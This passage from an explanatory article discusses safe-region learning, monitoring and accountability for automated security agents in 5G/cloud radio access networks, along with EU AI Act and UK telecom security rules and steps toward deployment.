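The limits in this example are guesses, and on a real network a change to one setting can affect many others. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, present a way to learn safe settings from the network itself. A cloud radio access network runs much of its base-station software on shared servers. Its safe operating region contains every setting u for which

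P(the network meets its requirements | the operator chooses u) ≥ δ

The operator chooses the safety level δ and the requirements, such as a minimum data rate over the next five minutes.

The method begins by observing the network without changing anything. Engineers supply a diagram of which variables influence others, to help separate causes from mere correlations. For example, if an operator gives its busiest cells the most computing power, then in the raw data, computing power might appear to cause delays that are really caused by traffic.

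The method then tries new settings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates how likely each setting is to meet the requirements and how uncertain that estimate is. A setting counts as safe only if the estimate minus a margin for uncertainty is at least δ. With δ at 80%, an estimate of 90% with a margin of 5 percentage points passes, but the same estimate with a margin of 15 points fails. Among the settings that pass, the method tries the one it expects to yield the most information for its cost. As the uncertainty shrinks, the set of settings known to be safe gradually grows.

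Hammar and colleagues tested this on a network of four base stations that ran as software on two servers, with virtual radio links. Their diagram had 220 variables and 367 causal links, and they collected measurements for 168 hours before the method changed any settings.

In one experiment, the method learned how large the load difference between two neighbouring cells should be before the busier one hands over a phone. If this threshold is too low, phones change cells too often and their data arrives at irregular intervals. The earlier measurements covered the whole range of thresholds, so the method needed almost no unsafe trials. It was about ten times as efficient as a version without the causal information.

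In the other experiment, the method learned how much processing power the base-station software needs. The measurements covered only 0.6 to 1.0 processor cores, out of a permitted range of 0.3 to 3. The method had to make several unsafe trials to explore the rest, and the causal information barely helped. An operator that has always run its network the same way would face a similar problem.

In a simulation of a simpler system, two reinforcement learning methods designed to respect safety limits each made more than 60,000 unsafe trials before settling, while the new method made about six. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the reinforcement learning methods were searching for a policy that used few resources, not mapping the safe region. When the load kept rising during the simulation, the new method's unsafe trials increased to about 20.

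Hammar and colleagues suggest using the safe region as a guardrail for automatic controllers, including those that respond to security incidents. But the safety and confidence levels they chose for the testbed would be too low for a defence that can cut off emergency calls. A safety level of 80% lets a setting violate the requirements up to one time in five, and a confidence level of 70% allows up to a 30% chance that the estimated region includes settings that violate them more often. An operator can require higher levels, but the method then learns more slowly.

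It also works too slowly to judge individual blocks, because the testbed delivered measurements only every 15 seconds. It would be more useful for finding the caps in advance, such as how many handovers the agent can delay before service suffers. Those caps would need extra margin, because the mathematical guarantees assume that the network's behaviour stays the same, and an attacker can change it.

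### Checking whether the agent knows the situation

Even within safe limits, an agent can make poor decisions when traffic differs from its training. In 2024, a team from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Ericsson designed a three-part framework for this problem. One part selects the situations the agent will experience in training, a digital twin lets it train safely, and a monitor watches it after installation. If the agent's results get worse, the monitor checks whether current conditions differ from those in training. It can then have the agent retrained or switch to another policy.

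The team illustrated this with an agent that divides the capacity of a simulated 5G cell between two services every three minutes. They trained 16 versions on data covering different shares of the possible combinations of traffic levels, then ran each for the equivalent of 80 days. Versions trained on less than a quarter of the combinations averaged about 85% of the best possible result. Those with broader training achieved 93% to 94%, and increasing coverage further made little difference.

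On the worst days, when results fell below 70% of the best possible, the agent had previously seen less than about a tenth of the traffic situations. An operator could track the same share for a security agent and withdraw its permission to block when the share falls too low. But a new kind of attack would also look unfamiliar, so this rule might disable the agent just when the network needed it. The operator would still have to keep fixed limits in force.

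A security agent is also harder to grade than the agent in the capacity example, where the researchers could calculate the best decision for every situation. For suspected floods on a live network, a monitor would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as failed calls and the engineers' reviews.

### Who is responsible for a wrong block?

These safeguards depend on people who have other work to do. *Cybersecurity research on digital twins lacks ‘real-world’ organisational insight, study warns*, from TransiT, a British research hub that uses digital twins to plan low-emission transport, reports on a review led by Stefanos Evripidou at the University of Glasgow. The team searched more than 1,800 academic publications on digital twins, cybersecurity and organisational obstacles, and examined 41 that included social or organisational perspectives. Work focused on cybersecurity was overwhelmingly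 technical.

The review covers digital twins in general, but several of its findings would apply to a mobile operator. One is security fatigue, in which employees look for shortcuts because security tasks get in the way of their main job. An engineer who has to review 50 false alarms in a shift may start to confirm blocks without checking them, and human supervision would then catch few mistakes.

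Another problem is unclear responsibility. *Glasgow study flags digital twin cyber risks in firms* (Mitchell, 2026) lists IT teams, operational specialists, data teams and outside suppliers among those who share it. If the agent ignores a new cell because nobody added it to the twin, the radio team might blame the data team, which might blame the agent's supplier. The security team may also want fast blocking, while managers judge the radio team by the number of dropped calls. The operator should therefore settle beforehand who updates the twin, who may change the caps and who can switch off the agent, including at night.

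Evripidou and colleagues recommend interviews and case studies in organisations that run digital twins. They also propose assessing a twin's security needs by its purpose, its importance and how closely it connects to the physical system. By those criteria, a twin that guides automatic blocking on a public network would need much stricter protection than one that planners use to compare sites for new masts.

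### Which rules apply?

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which can include public mobile networks. Developers of high-risk systems must design them to keep logs and to let people oversee, override and stop them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For systems listed in Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

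TwinGuard might not count as a high-risk system even then. Recital 55 of the Act, as adopted by the EU in 2024, describes safety components as those that protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A system that only blocks attacks would probably be excluded. If it also managed genuine overloads, such as a rush of phones reconnecting after an outage, its status would be less clear. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding.

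The main law for public networks in the UK is the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. It requires operators to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises, and to limit the harm if one occurs. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of their turnover. Under the Act, a compromise includes anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, so a defence that mistakenly disconnected a whole city could cause one without any attacker.

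Regulations from 2022 add more specific duties, such as keeping records of access to the most security-critical functions for at least 13 months, which would be a sensible minimum for the agent's logs too. Ofcom also requires phone companies to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available. None of these rules bans automatic blocking, but an operator would find it hard to defend a block that had no cap and no exception for emergencies.

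### How close is deployment?

The University of Surrey plans multi-cell tests, which would bring TwinGuard closer to deployment. An operator would still need tests with live radio, a trial in which it blocks nothing, and a limited rollout with low caps. There should be time for all of these before 6G arrives.

Private 5G networks, which serve a single site or organisation such as a port or factory, might adopt automated defences sooner. Their operators often know every device and can test during a planned shutdown. A wrong block affects fewer people, although it could still stop a crane or a production line.

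Daws (2026), in *Project AURA targets security gaps in private 5G*, reported on 26 November that the £2.4 million British project will develop an automated security layer for private 5G networks that combine equipment from several suppliers and serve critical national infrastructure. It is also meant to give network managers better visibility. AURA is a sign of demand for automated protection, but it doesn't yet show that such protection works in service.

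Buyers will also need evidence from someone other than the developer. Digital Catapult's *Assured 5G Technical Authority* describes a 15-month British programme to support the adoption of private 5G in manufacturing, logistics, clean energy and critical infrastructure. IoT Insider quotes a representative of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, who says the programme will independently test complete networks with equipment from several suppliers, providing the kind of evidence "no supplier can credibly produce about its own products". A test of an automated defence could include deliberately crashing the agent during a block to see whether the affected phones get their connection back.
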